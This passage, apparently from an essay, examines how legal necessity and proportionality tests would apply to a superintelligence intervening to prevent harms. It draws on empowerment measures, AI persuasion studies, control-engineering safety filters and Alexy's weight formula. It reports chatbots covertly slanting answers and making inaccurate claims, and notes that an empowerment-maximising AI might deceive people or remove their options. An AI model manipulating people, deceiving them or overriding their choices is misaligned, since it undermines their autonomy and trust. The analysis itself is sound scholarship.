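|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Her car is locked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Her taxi is cancelled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
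| Her engine fails half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Patrols turn back one trip in five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Somebody talks her out of driving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With the unreliable engine, for example, the squared probabilities add up to 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25, and log₂ 2.25 is about 1.17. Locking the car reduces her power exactly as much as cancelling the taxi, because the formula doesn't depend on what the goals are. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive almost the same formula from a list of assumptions. One of these, neutrality, is that only the distribution of probabilities matters, not which goal has which probability. Raz would reject this assumption, as he would Pattanaik and Xu's first one.

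The ranking also depends on the exponent, since the patrols are more restrictive than the locked car when ζ = 2 but less restrictive when ζ = 1. Heitzig and Potham have reasons for choosing 2, but a court would hardly want the legality of a measure to depend on those reasons.

A more worrying result is that an AI that maximises this kind of power would limit people's options, because people make mistakes when they have too many. It would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19, so someone with 40 options could "gain" power by losing 21 of them. This is partly reasonable, since choosing from a very long menu is hard, but it allows an intervener to present taking options away as a benefit.

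### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes a case in which a smaller intervention may be more restrictive than a larger one. A very powerful AI aims to ensure that a man has at least $1,000,000. From its knowledge of his mind and surroundings, it predicts that he will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives him $250. He then makes the $999,750, as he would have done anyway. It is unclear how much of this he achieved by his own strength.

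Yudkowsky describes two opposing views of this case. On the first, the man made 99.975% of the money and the AI contributed 0.025%, because the AI gave him $250 and left, and he would have had only that $250 if he hadn't worked. On the second, he only had the illusion of steering his future, because the AI chose the sum by predicting his decision and would have given him the whole $1,000,000 if he had been going to do nothing.

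The first view's next example is another AI, which also wants him to have at least $1,000,000 but gives him that amount whatever he is going to earn. He earns his $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. On the second view, this AI did interfere less than the one that gave him $250. Every dollar he earned now added to his total, so the AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

If the second AI had given him the same million because it wanted him to have exactly $1,999,750, then on the second view he would again have been constrained. People who hold the first view find this somewhat worrying, because two identical gifts would restrict him to different degrees depending on the reasoning behind them. People who hold the second view accept this, since people can care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself.

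If the man earns an amount m, the first AI leaves him with $1,000,000 or m, whichever is larger, and the second leaves him with m + $1,000,000. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested in a comment that what matters is what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less, not the algorithm it used. This seems right, and it makes the last step less scary. The two gifts of a million are identical, but only the first AI's gift depended on how much he earned.

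Another case also supports the second view. Suppose the first AI makes no prediction, waits until the man has finished earning, and then tops him up to $1,000,000. Unless he earns more than that, his work makes no difference to how much he ends up with. Paying the same top-up in advance, based on a reliable prediction, does not seem to restore his control.

Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, measure a person's freedom by her "menu", the set of outcomes for herself that she can bring about by varying her choices. If the man can earn anything up to $999,750, his menu with the first AI contains only $1,000,000, while his menu with the second runs from $1,000,000 to $1,999,750. His empowerment with the first AI depends on when it is measured. Suppose he either works fully or not at all, and only his final wealth counts as an outcome. His empowerment is zero bits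 before the first AI decides on its gift, since both choices lead to $1,000,000, and one bit after he has received the $250. With the second AI, it is one bit at both times.

But the second view can't be the whole measure of restriction. Unemployment insurance also weakens the connection between work and income, and few people feel less free because they have it. More importantly, anything that reliably prevents a harm stops that harm from depending on anyone's choice, which is the purpose of preventing it. If the necessity test compares only equally effective means, this loss is the same for all of them, so the test should compare what else stops depending on the person. Locking the woman's car takes away one way of getting home. A superintelligence could instead arrange her whole evening with a dozen pushes, each much smaller than a locked door, so that she ends up in one particular taxi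 at one particular time. That would leave much less of the evening up to her than locking the car would.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that measures based on which states remain reachable can miss a bystander's loss of influence, because a state may stay reachable only through someone else's actions. When they trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence, a bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the setting.

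### Persuasion

In the table above, talking the woman out of driving takes away none of her power, because she could still drive home if she wanted to. But if the superintelligence can find words that work on her every time, it determines what she will do. Raz holds that manipulation invades a person's autonomy even when it leaves all her options in place, because it interferes with how she decides.

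Several large experiments have measured how persuasive current AI is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt shifts agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagree at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

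The most effective strategy was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This sounds like ordinary argument, which most people would regard as a mild means. However, the facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. A superintelligence might therefore lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth.

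AI also persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters in 18,978 conversations. The debaters, four of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. So an AI could make its persuasion milder by writing more slowly and briefly.

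But an intervener wants to change what people do, not only what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 people and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Providing information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for changing behaviour. Helping people plan how they would act worked better, as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones. This suggests that the techniques that change behaviour may not be the ones that make argument seem like a mild intervention. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the study is poor evidence that AI could talk down someone determined to do harm.

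Participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, it argued against some voters' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

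This doesn't show that openness works better than stealth, because 40% of the people in the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to slant its answers, and it moved them by 0.168 standard deviations. So the hidden slant had some effect once people were talking about the subject, and a superintelligence would probably be better at bringing the subject up.

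At present, persuasion is mild, a bit like giving advice to the chemist, but it fails too often to replace a locked car. A superintelligence could make persuasion more reliable, and then it would be less obviously mild. Reliability alone doesn't make it restrictive, since a sign saying that a bridge has collapsed stops nearly every driver and wrongs nobody, as long as the bridge really has collapsed. Persuasion seems restrictive when people would have reacted the same way even if the facts had been different. The results of Velez and colleagues are slightly uncomfortable on this point, because their openly persuasive chatbot argued against whatever each person believed and changed minds in both directions. It moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations one way and opponents 0.22 the other way. Some of that movement may be healthy, because hearing the other side's best arguments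 can reasonably make anyone less certain.

One possible check, used in *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to compare the changes in opinion that chatbots cause with those seen in deliberative polls, where people discuss the same proposals with one another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at whether a conversation leaves someone with a distorted picture of the world or acting against their own values. By that standard, an honest argument could persuade people every time and still count as a mild intervention. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't rule out deception. They acknowledge that an AI maximising it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped people reach more of their goals.

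### When two means cannot be ranked

Since every measure fails in some cases, one option is to use several and call one means milder than another only if it is at least as mild on all of them and milder on at least one. Basteck and Lojkine are similarly cautious when they compare menus by inclusion, counting one menu as offering more freedom only if it contains everything in the other. Both approaches leave many pairs unranked.

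Suppose the superintelligence can either lock the woman's car for eight hours or phone her sister, who will collect her. The lock restricts her movement, while the call reveals something private. Neither seems clearly milder. They aren't equally restrictive either. If they were, locking the car for seven hours would be milder than the call, and that isn't clear.

Both the lock and the call therefore pass the necessity test. The test can permit a large set of means rather than a single least restrictive one. If 1,000 equally effective means have independent, random ratings on each measure, without ties, then only one passes when there is one measure, about 7 pass on average when there are two, and about 29 when there are three. Real ratings would be correlated, which could make the set smaller or larger, but adding means or measures would usually enlarge it.

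The superintelligence must then use its own judgement to choose from this set. If it always phones a relative and never locks a car, it has in effect decided for everybody that privacy matters less than movement, and nobody could use the necessity test to object. Its choices could also become more restrictive over time, even if none is clearly more restrictive than the one before it. It might lock the car for seven hours in one case, phone the sister in the next, and lock the car for eight hours in the one after that.

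One remedy is to let people say in advance which interventions they would mind least. If the woman would rather lose her car for the night than have her sister find out, then losing the car is the less restrictive option for her. The superintelligence would have to guess for people who have never said.

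## How greater ability changes the mildest effective option

A more capable agent can usually do everything a less capable one can, and more. This is the main reason to expect that a superintelligence would nearly always have a mild means available. Different measures of intensity rank many pairs of means differently, so suppose we have chosen one measure, and that every means M has a single intensity i(M) and an effectiveness e(M).

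### The argument from more options

Let A be the set of means open to an agent, and let e* be the level of effectiveness that a means has to reach. The mildest effective option then has the intensity

m(A) = min { i(M) : M in A, e(M) ≥ e* }.

Now suppose the agent becomes more capable by gaining new means and losing none, so its new set B contains everything in A. Then m(B) ≤ m(A), because the mildest effective means in A is still in B and still reaches e*. The police can arrest the woman who has had five drinks or take away her keys. A superintelligence could do either and could also delay her engine, so its mildest means is at least as mild as theirs.

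This argument is valid, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, because a minimum that never rises can still stay well above zero. For example, the lowest intensity might fall from 10 to 8, then to 7, then to 6.5, halving its distance from 6 each time the agent's ability doubled, without ever getting below 6. Whether such a floor exists depends on the harm, and some harms seem to have one.

The argument also assumes that e* stays fixed, whereas a court may judge effectiveness against the best means now available. Suppose that, in the amateur chemist's case, a means counts as effective if it comes within three percentage points of the best one. An agent that can offer only advice, licensing or an extinguisher must use the extinguisher, which prevents 95% of fires. If the agent then learns how to find and seize the chemicals, which prevents 99%, e* rises from 92% to 96%. The extinguisher no longer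 qualifies, so seizure becomes the mildest effective means, and the chemist is worse off because the agent gained an option.

A superintelligence would probably keep finding slightly more effective means, so a standard tied to the best of them could rise towards certain prevention and exclude more and more mild options. Whoever sets the threshold of harm would also have to say how much prevention is enough. Lazar's version of necessity avoids the problem because it requires judging whether four more points of prevention are worth a seizure.

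An agent may also lose mild options as its ability grows. A neighbour can advise the chemist to work outdoors, and the chemist can ignore the advice. The same words from a superintelligence might work every time, or cause alarm, so it may no longer be able to give advice that is easy to ignore. It could ask the neighbour to pass the advice on, but that would only hide where the advice came from.

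### What engineers mean by "least restrictive"

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer cars, aircraft and robots, face a version of this problem in which they can calculate the effect of ability. A safety filter is an automatic supervisor that changes an operator's action (the operator can be a person or another program) only when it would lead to danger. In this field, "least restrictive" is a technical term for one particular kind of filter.

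Its definition starts with the failure set, which contains every situation in which the harm has already happened. For a racing car, these are the situations in which the car is off the track or touching another car. A function g(x) measures the margin between the situation x and failure, and is negative inside the failure set. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the supervisor takes control now and does as well as it can:

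V(x) = max over the supervisor's courses of action of (min over future times of g).

If V(x) is negative, the harm will happen whatever the supervisor does. The safe set contains all the situations where V(x) ≥ 0, so the supervisor can still prevent the harm. A car speeding towards a wall ten metres away is outside the safe set, although it has not crashed yet.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) gives the rule for the least restrictive filter. While V(x) > 0, the operator's action goes through unchanged. When V(x) = 0, the last moment at which waiting is safe, the supervisor takes over and applies its own safest action.

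Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and the supervisor can do nothing except brake. A car with speed v that brakes at a rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so at a distance d from the obstacle

V = d − v²/(2a).

At 30 m/s, a supervisor that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop the car, so it has to take over 90 metres before the obstacle. One that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 30²/(2 × 9) = 50 metres. The stronger supervisor can leave the driver alone for another 40 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, during which she may notice the obstacle and brake herself.

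But the stronger supervisor brakes much harder for a driver who notices nothing. If nine drivers in ten would react during those 40 metres, the weaker supervisor brakes at 5 m/s² for all ten, while the stronger one brakes at 9 m/s² for one. Most people would probably prefer the second arrangement. The stronger supervisor could also brake gently at 90 metres, as the weaker one does, so the argument from more options holds here, but it doesn't show which option is milder.

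More powerful technology in people's hands has the opposite effect. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car to illustrate how the safe set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as speed rises. At 60 m/s, even the supervisor with strong brakes needs 200 metres to stop, more than twice what the one with weak brakes needed at 30 m/s. If a superintelligence arrives with faster and more dangerous tools for everyone, its interventions might not come later or less often.

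### Rare corrections and small corrections

The filter that switches on only when V = 0, which we can call a last-resort filter, does not take into account what the operator was trying to do once it takes over. Wang and colleagues call this kind of switching "least restrictive in principle", but warn that it can cause erratic motion when the operator keeps pushing towards the boundary. Other filters, which we can call closest-action filters, are always active and select the safe action closest to the operator's own.

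Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a closest-action filter for racing cars. At each moment it picks the action u that minimises

‖u_driver − u‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

Here Q(x, u) is the safety value if u happens now and the supervisor acts as safely as possible afterwards. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, limits how quickly safety may decline. They set γ to 0.7, so no single step could use up more than 30% of the remaining margin.

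Their filter ran 30 times a second. With the same settings, the car with strong brakes travels one metre between updates, so a driver who keeps her speed loses a metre of margin each time. That is more than 30% of the margin once the margin falls below 3.3 metres, so the filter starts to brake about 53 metres from the obstacle instead of 50. It brakes very lightly at first and reaches half strength when 1.7 metres of margin remain. With γ = 0.9 it would start at 60 metres and build up more slowly. If the driver is already braking a little, the filter adds only the braking that is still needed. A driver who never lifts her foot off the accelerator will end up with nearly full braking from either filter, so she gains only a less sudden start.

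So "least restrictive" can mean making corrections as rare as possible or as small as possible, and one filter may not achieve both. The same ambiguity exists in law, where it isn't obvious whether a night in a cell restricts someone more than a month of reporting to a police station every morning.

### How drivers reacted

Oh and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on 83 volunteers, who drove a realistic simulation of the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel, pedals and one slower car to overtake. Everyone first drove for five minutes without help. For the next ten minutes, 29 people had a last-resort filter, 29 had a closest-action filter and 25 had no filter. The researchers told all of them that they might be receiving AI assistance. Both filters used the same estimate of V, and arrows on the screen showed every correction. Everyone then drove for another five minutes without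 help, so the researchers could see whether people had come to depend on the filters.

The researchers counted collisions and departures from the track. They measured the size of a correction as the distance between the driver's inputs and the inputs that reached the car. They measured comfort partly by how abruptly the car's acceleration changed. After each session, they asked the drivers how much control they felt they had, how smooth the drive was and how satisfied they were.

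Drivers with the closest-action filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. They also had slightly fewer than drivers with the last-resort filter, but that difference was not statistically significant. The closest-action filter made corrections during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305). If these averages cover only the moments of correction, the two filters changed the driving by almost the same total amount. If they cover the whole session, as the paper's charts do, the closest-action filter's total was about 40% lower.

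Drivers with the closest-action filter, which intervened more often, felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, found the drive smoother, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers without a filter felt most in control, but not significantly more than the closest-action group. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter "does not compromise human agency" compared with having no filter. That is a bit strong, since comparing 29 people with 25 could easily miss a modest loss.

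This is fairly important evidence for the conjecture. If the intensity of an interference depends on how people experience it, searching for the mildest means may lead to more interventions, each harder to notice. The assisted drivers may also have come to depend on the help. In the last session, both assisted groups drove slower laps than they had with help, while the unassisted group kept improving, though these differences were not significant either.

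A driving simulator can show how people react to corrections of different sizes, because it can produce thousands of them in ten minutes, but it is much weaker evidence about governing people. Everyone in the study agreed on what counted as failure, and the drivers wanted to avoid it as much as the engineers did. After a crash, they only had to restart. Oh and colleagues compare the list of conditions under which a filter must keep people safe to a social contract between operators, the public and policymakers. The contract for a racetrack has only two conditions, staying on the track and not hitting the other car. Nobody has written one for a city. The woman who has had five drinks is a little like the racing drivers, since she doesn't want to crash, and she might accept small corrections to her steering. An arsonist wants the outcome that the filter exists to prevent, and would hardly feel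 freer because each correction was small.

Tests on a real aircraft come slightly closer to an operator who resists. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a modified F-16 fighter jet with a filter that mixes the pilot's command with a prepared escape manoeuvre. The manoeuvre gets the weight

λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the remaining margin, as long as it isn't negative, and β sets how late the filter steps in. At the boundary λ is 1 and the manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command entirely. In 14 tests during September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft within its altitude limits, and a delay in the controls let it exceed the g-force limits by only fractions of a g. It restricted movement towards an altitude limit but not away from it. On paper, λ never quite reaches zero,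 so a filter of this form would always be correcting the pilot by an amount too small to feel. But the pilot had agreed to the limits before trying to break them, which an unwilling citizen would not have done.

### Better searching and fewer interventions

A supervisor also has to work out whether a situation is still safe. Wang and colleagues note that exact methods for computing the safe set can handle only about six variables, because the work grows exponentially with each one added. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables give 10¹² combinations. The racing filter used 133 variables, which would give 10²⁶⁶, so Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network for more than three weeks to approximate V.

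An approximation that misses a way out will make the filter intervene when it didn't have to. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, turn this into a definition of restrictiveness. Their filter simulates the operator's next action, followed by N possible plans for what could come after it. If at least one plan stays safe, the action goes through. If none does, the filter falls back on a safe plan that it stored earlier. The filter is ε-restrictive if, whenever it overrides the operator, another plan drawn in the same way would have a probability of at most ε of being safe. They prove that

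N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

plans are enough, where β is now the probability that the guarantee fails. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this means 757 plans, and for ε = 0.01 it means 7,569.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot at every possible position among some obstacles. Increasing the number of plans from 379 to 7,569 reduced the positions at which it intervened from 4,717 to 4,549, a drop of less than 4%. How the plans were drawn mattered more. An older method, which concentrates on one route at a time, intervened at 5,601 positions even with 7,569 plans, more than a search across several different routes did with 379. This supports the idea that a cleverer supervisor could leave people alone more often, and suggests that it would need to search varied options as well as search quickly.

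Park and colleagues acknowledge that ε is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness, because it depends on which plans the filter draws. A filter that simulated only emergency stops could have a very low ε while overriding drivers with plenty of room to go round on the left. Similarly, a government that had compared a thousand versions of the same ban could truthfully say it had looked hard for alternatives.

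They also tested the filter at a simulated crossing without traffic lights, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. The filter could change the vehicles' speeds but not their routes.

| Vehicles | Cases with a collision if unfiltered | Cases in which the filter intervened | Interventions that no collision required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 23 |

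The filter prevented every collision, but with five vehicles most of its interventions were unnecessary. Three vehicles make three pairs that could collide and five make ten, so the filter had more to search. A supervisor of a whole city would face far more combinations. A superintelligence might search them well enough to avoid most of the unnecessary interventions, but its task would get harder as its ability grew.

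A supervisor may not need to know everything about what is safe. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of computing the safe set in simulated, program-driven car races, using the same closest-action filter with each. With the exact safe set, the car never crashed and passed 80 gates on average. With one learned approximation, which had a false-unsafe rate of 37%, it also never crashed and passed 90. They attribute this to the approximation being accurate in the situations that mattered for finishing the race. So a supervisor could be badly wrong about options nobody wants and still leave people plenty of freedom to choose.

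### Watching as the price of a light touch

The last-resort filter left drivers alone about 80% of the time, but it monitored them constantly, which a count of corrections doesn't show. Thirty times a second, the racing system received the car's speed, its tyre slip, its distance from the track edges in eleven directions, the rival's position, and the driver's latest steering and pedal inputs.

A supervisor that checked less often would have to intervene earlier. If the supervisor with strong brakes checks on the car only every half second, the car can travel 15 metres between checks, so the supervisor has to act 65 metres from the obstacle instead of 50. If it checks every two seconds, it has to act at 110 metres, earlier than a supervisor with weak brakes that watches continuously. Borquez simulated a small robot whose filter could react only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. When the filter waited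 until the robot reached the true boundary of the safe set, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs avoided collisions. Triggering the filter earlier, to allow for the worst that could happen before the next update, raised this to between 67 and 86.

Smaller corrections need a different kind of information. In its basic form, a last-resort filter needs only a measure of how dangerous the situation is, whereas a closest-action filter also needs information about what the operator is trying to do. In a car, it can get this from the wheel and pedals. But to find the intervention that interferes least with the woman's plans, the superintelligence has to know why she wants to drive. A taxi home would suit her if she is tired, but not if she is fetching insulin for a friend.

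A cruder measure can work with much less information about people. A speed limiter that keeps every car below 50 km/h restricts every driver but requires no information about any of them. If being watched is itself an interference, the speed limiter could be milder overall than a targeted measure that relies on monitoring, and greater ability would not change that unless it also reduced the need to monitor people.

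Monitoring that reveals only danger can reduce that need. A smoke detector in the chemist's flat reports only smoke, while a camera above the workbench would also record who visits. A device in the woman's car could calculate V on the spot, send a signal only when V reached zero, and erase everything else. This would prevent much of the loss of privacy, especially if people could check that the device erased the data.

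But narrow signs of danger tend to come late. By the time there is smoke, it is too late for advice, though an extinguisher will still work. An alarm early enough for advice to help would have to monitor the chemist's purchases, conversations and perhaps moods, so it would no longer be very narrow. A superintelligence that received only the word "danger" would also have little basis for choosing a gentle response, and might have to cut off the power to the whole flat.

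It could instead look more closely only after an alarm. Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million are about to cause serious harm, and that the alarm detects 99 of them and goes off wrongly for 1% of everyone else. The superintelligence would then examine about 10,100 people, roughly 1% of the population, and about 99% of them would be harmless. That is far better than examining everybody, but how private it would be depends on what else the superintelligence can infer, since a very capable agent could learn a lot about a person from the timing of a few alarms.

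### When no mild option exists

Some cases that are hard for the police would be easy for a superintelligence. If a man is going to shoot somebody in ten seconds, a police officer may have to shoot him first. A superintelligence could jam his gun, but only if it already had a device in or near the gun. To be able to jam any gun, it would need such devices nearly everywhere. The racing filter could correct drivers gently because it was already connected to the steering and brakes, and a superintelligence would need similar access to people's belongings long before it intervened.

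In other cases, more ability helps less. Suppose a mother is about to move abroad for good with her child, and the father, who is staying, would lose his daily life with the child. Somebody has decided that this harm is above the threshold. A superintelligence could resolve many such conflicts by finding the mother an equally good job nearby, or by making the journey between the two countries quick and free. But if each parent wants the child to grow up in their own country, one of them will not get what they want. The vehicles at the crossing were also in conflict, but one could wait a second and then carry on as before. A conflict over something that cannot be shared, divided or postponed keeps m(A) from falling below a certain level, however large A becomes.

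A supervisor with a fast enough drone could let someone climb alone without a rope and intervene only if she fell. A fall from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds, so the safe set would include almost the whole climb and even the first part of the fall. By the standards of safety filters, she would be almost completely free. But if she values the climb partly because her life depends on her own skill, the drone takes that away before she leaves the ground. Anything else that reliably prevented her death would do the same, so no effective option would be mild for her.

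Hiding the drone would preserve her experience of the climb, but the danger she believed in would not be real. Many climbers may care more about concentration or simplicity than about the danger itself, and for them a drone might be a small loss. The superintelligence would have to know which kind of climber she was. Perhaps a risk that she takes only with her own life should not be above the threshold. If it is, though, greater ability will not produce a mild way to remove it.

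A third difficulty arises when the opponent is another superintelligence. Engineers deal with opponents by treating V as the result of a game. *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the supervisor maximises the smallest future margin, while a disturbance, which may be a real adversary, minimises it. The supervisor's advantage over its opponent then matters, rather than its absolute ability. If a rival can cancel 4 of the 9 m/s² at which the supervisor brakes, 5 m/s² is left, and the supervisor has to take over at 90 metres again. If the rival can cancel all 9, no distance is enough. Doubling the supervisor's braking power to 18 m/s² doesn't help if the rival can now cancel 13, because that still leaves 5 m/s².

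Oh and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in car racing. If they had treated the rival car as an adversary, overtaking would have been impossible, because a hostile driver alongside can always swerve into you. They instead treated it as ordinary traffic, which made racing possible but meant they could not guarantee that the cars would never collide. A superintelligence that must never lose to a rival might reasonably refuse to let one come close to matching its abilities, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper does, although this ends all further technological progress.

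Rivals also make outcomes hard to predict. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that predicting another superintelligence requires modeling how it makes decisions, and that there may be no shortcut to running through all of its reasoning. If both use their full capacity and respond to each other, often neither can foresee the result in time. He concludes that a superintelligence should be humble and cautious. It should seek others' support before acting, take a small step, wait to see how people react, and often refrain from doing what it thinks best if that would be disruptive.

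This advice is sensible when there is time to follow it, but a fire that will start tonight leaves little time for small steps. Unpredictability also reduces the reliability of mild means more than that of harsh ones, because mild means often work only if a prediction is right. Delaying the woman's engine by ten minutes keeps her from driving only if her friend comes downstairs, while locking the car works either way.

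The superintelligence could still try the delay first and lock the car if nobody came, because V stays positive until she drives off. If the friend comes seven times in ten, it would have to lock the car only three times in ten. It can therefore try mild means first as long as it has a harsher one in reserve that it knows will work. It may have no such reserve against a rival that it can neither overpower nor predict, and it would then have reason to use the harsh means at once.

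## Proportionality when an intervention costs almost nothing

If a superintelligence finds a mild and effective way to intervene, the intervention passes the necessity test, and only proportionality in the narrow sense could still rule it out. But the less an intervention restricts freedom, the less there is to weigh against its benefit.

### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns his rule that a greater detriment needs a more important aim into a quotient, the weight formula:

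Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i is the principle that a measure restricts, such as freedom, and j is the principle it serves, such as safety.

- Iᵢ is the intensity with which the measure interferes with i.
- Iⱼ is the intensity with which j would suffer if nobody took the measure.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights, meaning how important the two principles are apart from the case. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
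- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Alexy rates intensities and abstract weights as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if the quotient is above 1 and passes if it is below 1. If the quotient is exactly 1, the legislature has discretion over whether to take the measure.

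His main illustration is a case about *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf awarded the officer 12,000 marks in damages, and the magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The judges regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression because it could make the magazine's staff less willing to go on working as before, so the numerator is 4. The denominator depends on how much the officer would be harmed if he got no damages. "Born murderer" came from a series of jokes that gave people comic surnames at birth, so the harm to him was moderate at most. The quotient was therefore at least 4/2 = 2, and damages for that phrase were disproportionate. "Cripple" humiliated him, which was a serious harm, so the quotient was 4/4 = 1 and the judges let the award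 for that word stand.

In Alexy's account of a ruling on cannabis, the reliability factors limit how severe a ban can be. The ban certainly restricted people's freedom, but the legislature's view that it was necessary to protect public health was only plausible, which gives a reliability of ½. Even if the danger to health was serious, the denominator was 4 × ½ = 2, so the ban could pass only if it was no more than a moderate interference. A superintelligence's better knowledge helps it find milder means, but it also makes harsher means easier to justify. If it knew such a ban was necessary, it could replace the ½ with a 1, and the formula would then allow even a serious interference.

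Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, objects that "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank interferences and don't show that a moderate one is twice as bad as a light one, so the numbers 1, 2 and 4 are arbitrary, and 1, 10 and 15 would preserve the same order. This makes no difference in the *Titanic* case, where only two intensities matter. But suppose a serious interference with a principle of light abstract weight prevents moderate harm to a principle of moderate weight. Alexy's numbers give a quotient of (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1, a tie, while the other numbers give (15 × 1)/(10 × 10) = 0.15, and the measure easily passes. Alexy defends the numbers as mere illustrations of judgements that lawyers still have to justify by argument.

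### Interferences lighter than "light"

Preventing the woman who has had five drinks from killing somebody is of serious importance, which scores 4. If we call a night in a cell a serious interference, dividing interference by importance gives 4/4 = 1. Taking her keys might be a moderate interference, which gives 2/4, and delaying her engine's start is a light one, which gives 1/4.

A man who has had half a glass of wine is barely more dangerous than a sober driver, so stopping him is of only light importance. Delaying his engine by ten minutes gives 1/1, a tie. A ten-second delay also gives a tie, because the scale has nothing below "light".

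Alexy also describes a scale with nine steps, which divides each of the three classes into three and runs from 1 to 256, doubling at each step. On this scale, a ten-second delay might fall on the lowest step (1) and its benefit on the next (2). The quotient is then ½, and the intervention passes. Finer scales produce fewer ties. Of the possible pairs of ratings, a third are ties on the three-step scale, a ninth on the nine-step scale, and almost none on a continuous one. On a continuous scale, any benefit, however small, outweighs an interference that is mild enough.

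Giving freedom a higher abstract weight would make the proportionality test harder to pass, but a sufficiently capable agent could probably still pass it by making its interference milder. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* describes abstract weight as a priority between principles that operates independently of how intense the interference is. But the formula multiplies abstract weight by intensity. If freedom had four times the abstract weight of safety, an interference would have to be a quarter as intense to pass as it would if the two weights were equal.

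Alexy rejects continuous scales in legal reasoning. He points out that it is often hard enough to tell light from serious, and that a scale with 27 classes would already be incomprehensible, since nobody knows what "seriously slightly moderate" means. Judges need to understand their ratings because they have to justify them.

A superintelligence could perhaps distinguish a thousand grades of intensity. But if it owes a justification to the people it restricts, they have to understand its ratings, so Alexy's argument for a coarse scale still applies. The coarse scale gives them little protection, because a tie permits the intervention. With equal abstract weights, a light interference to prevent a serious harm reaches a tie even when the evidence of danger is rated only "not evidently false", since 1/(4 × ¼) = 1. The intervention is therefore permitted however the evidence on either side is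 rated.

### How the risk threshold falls

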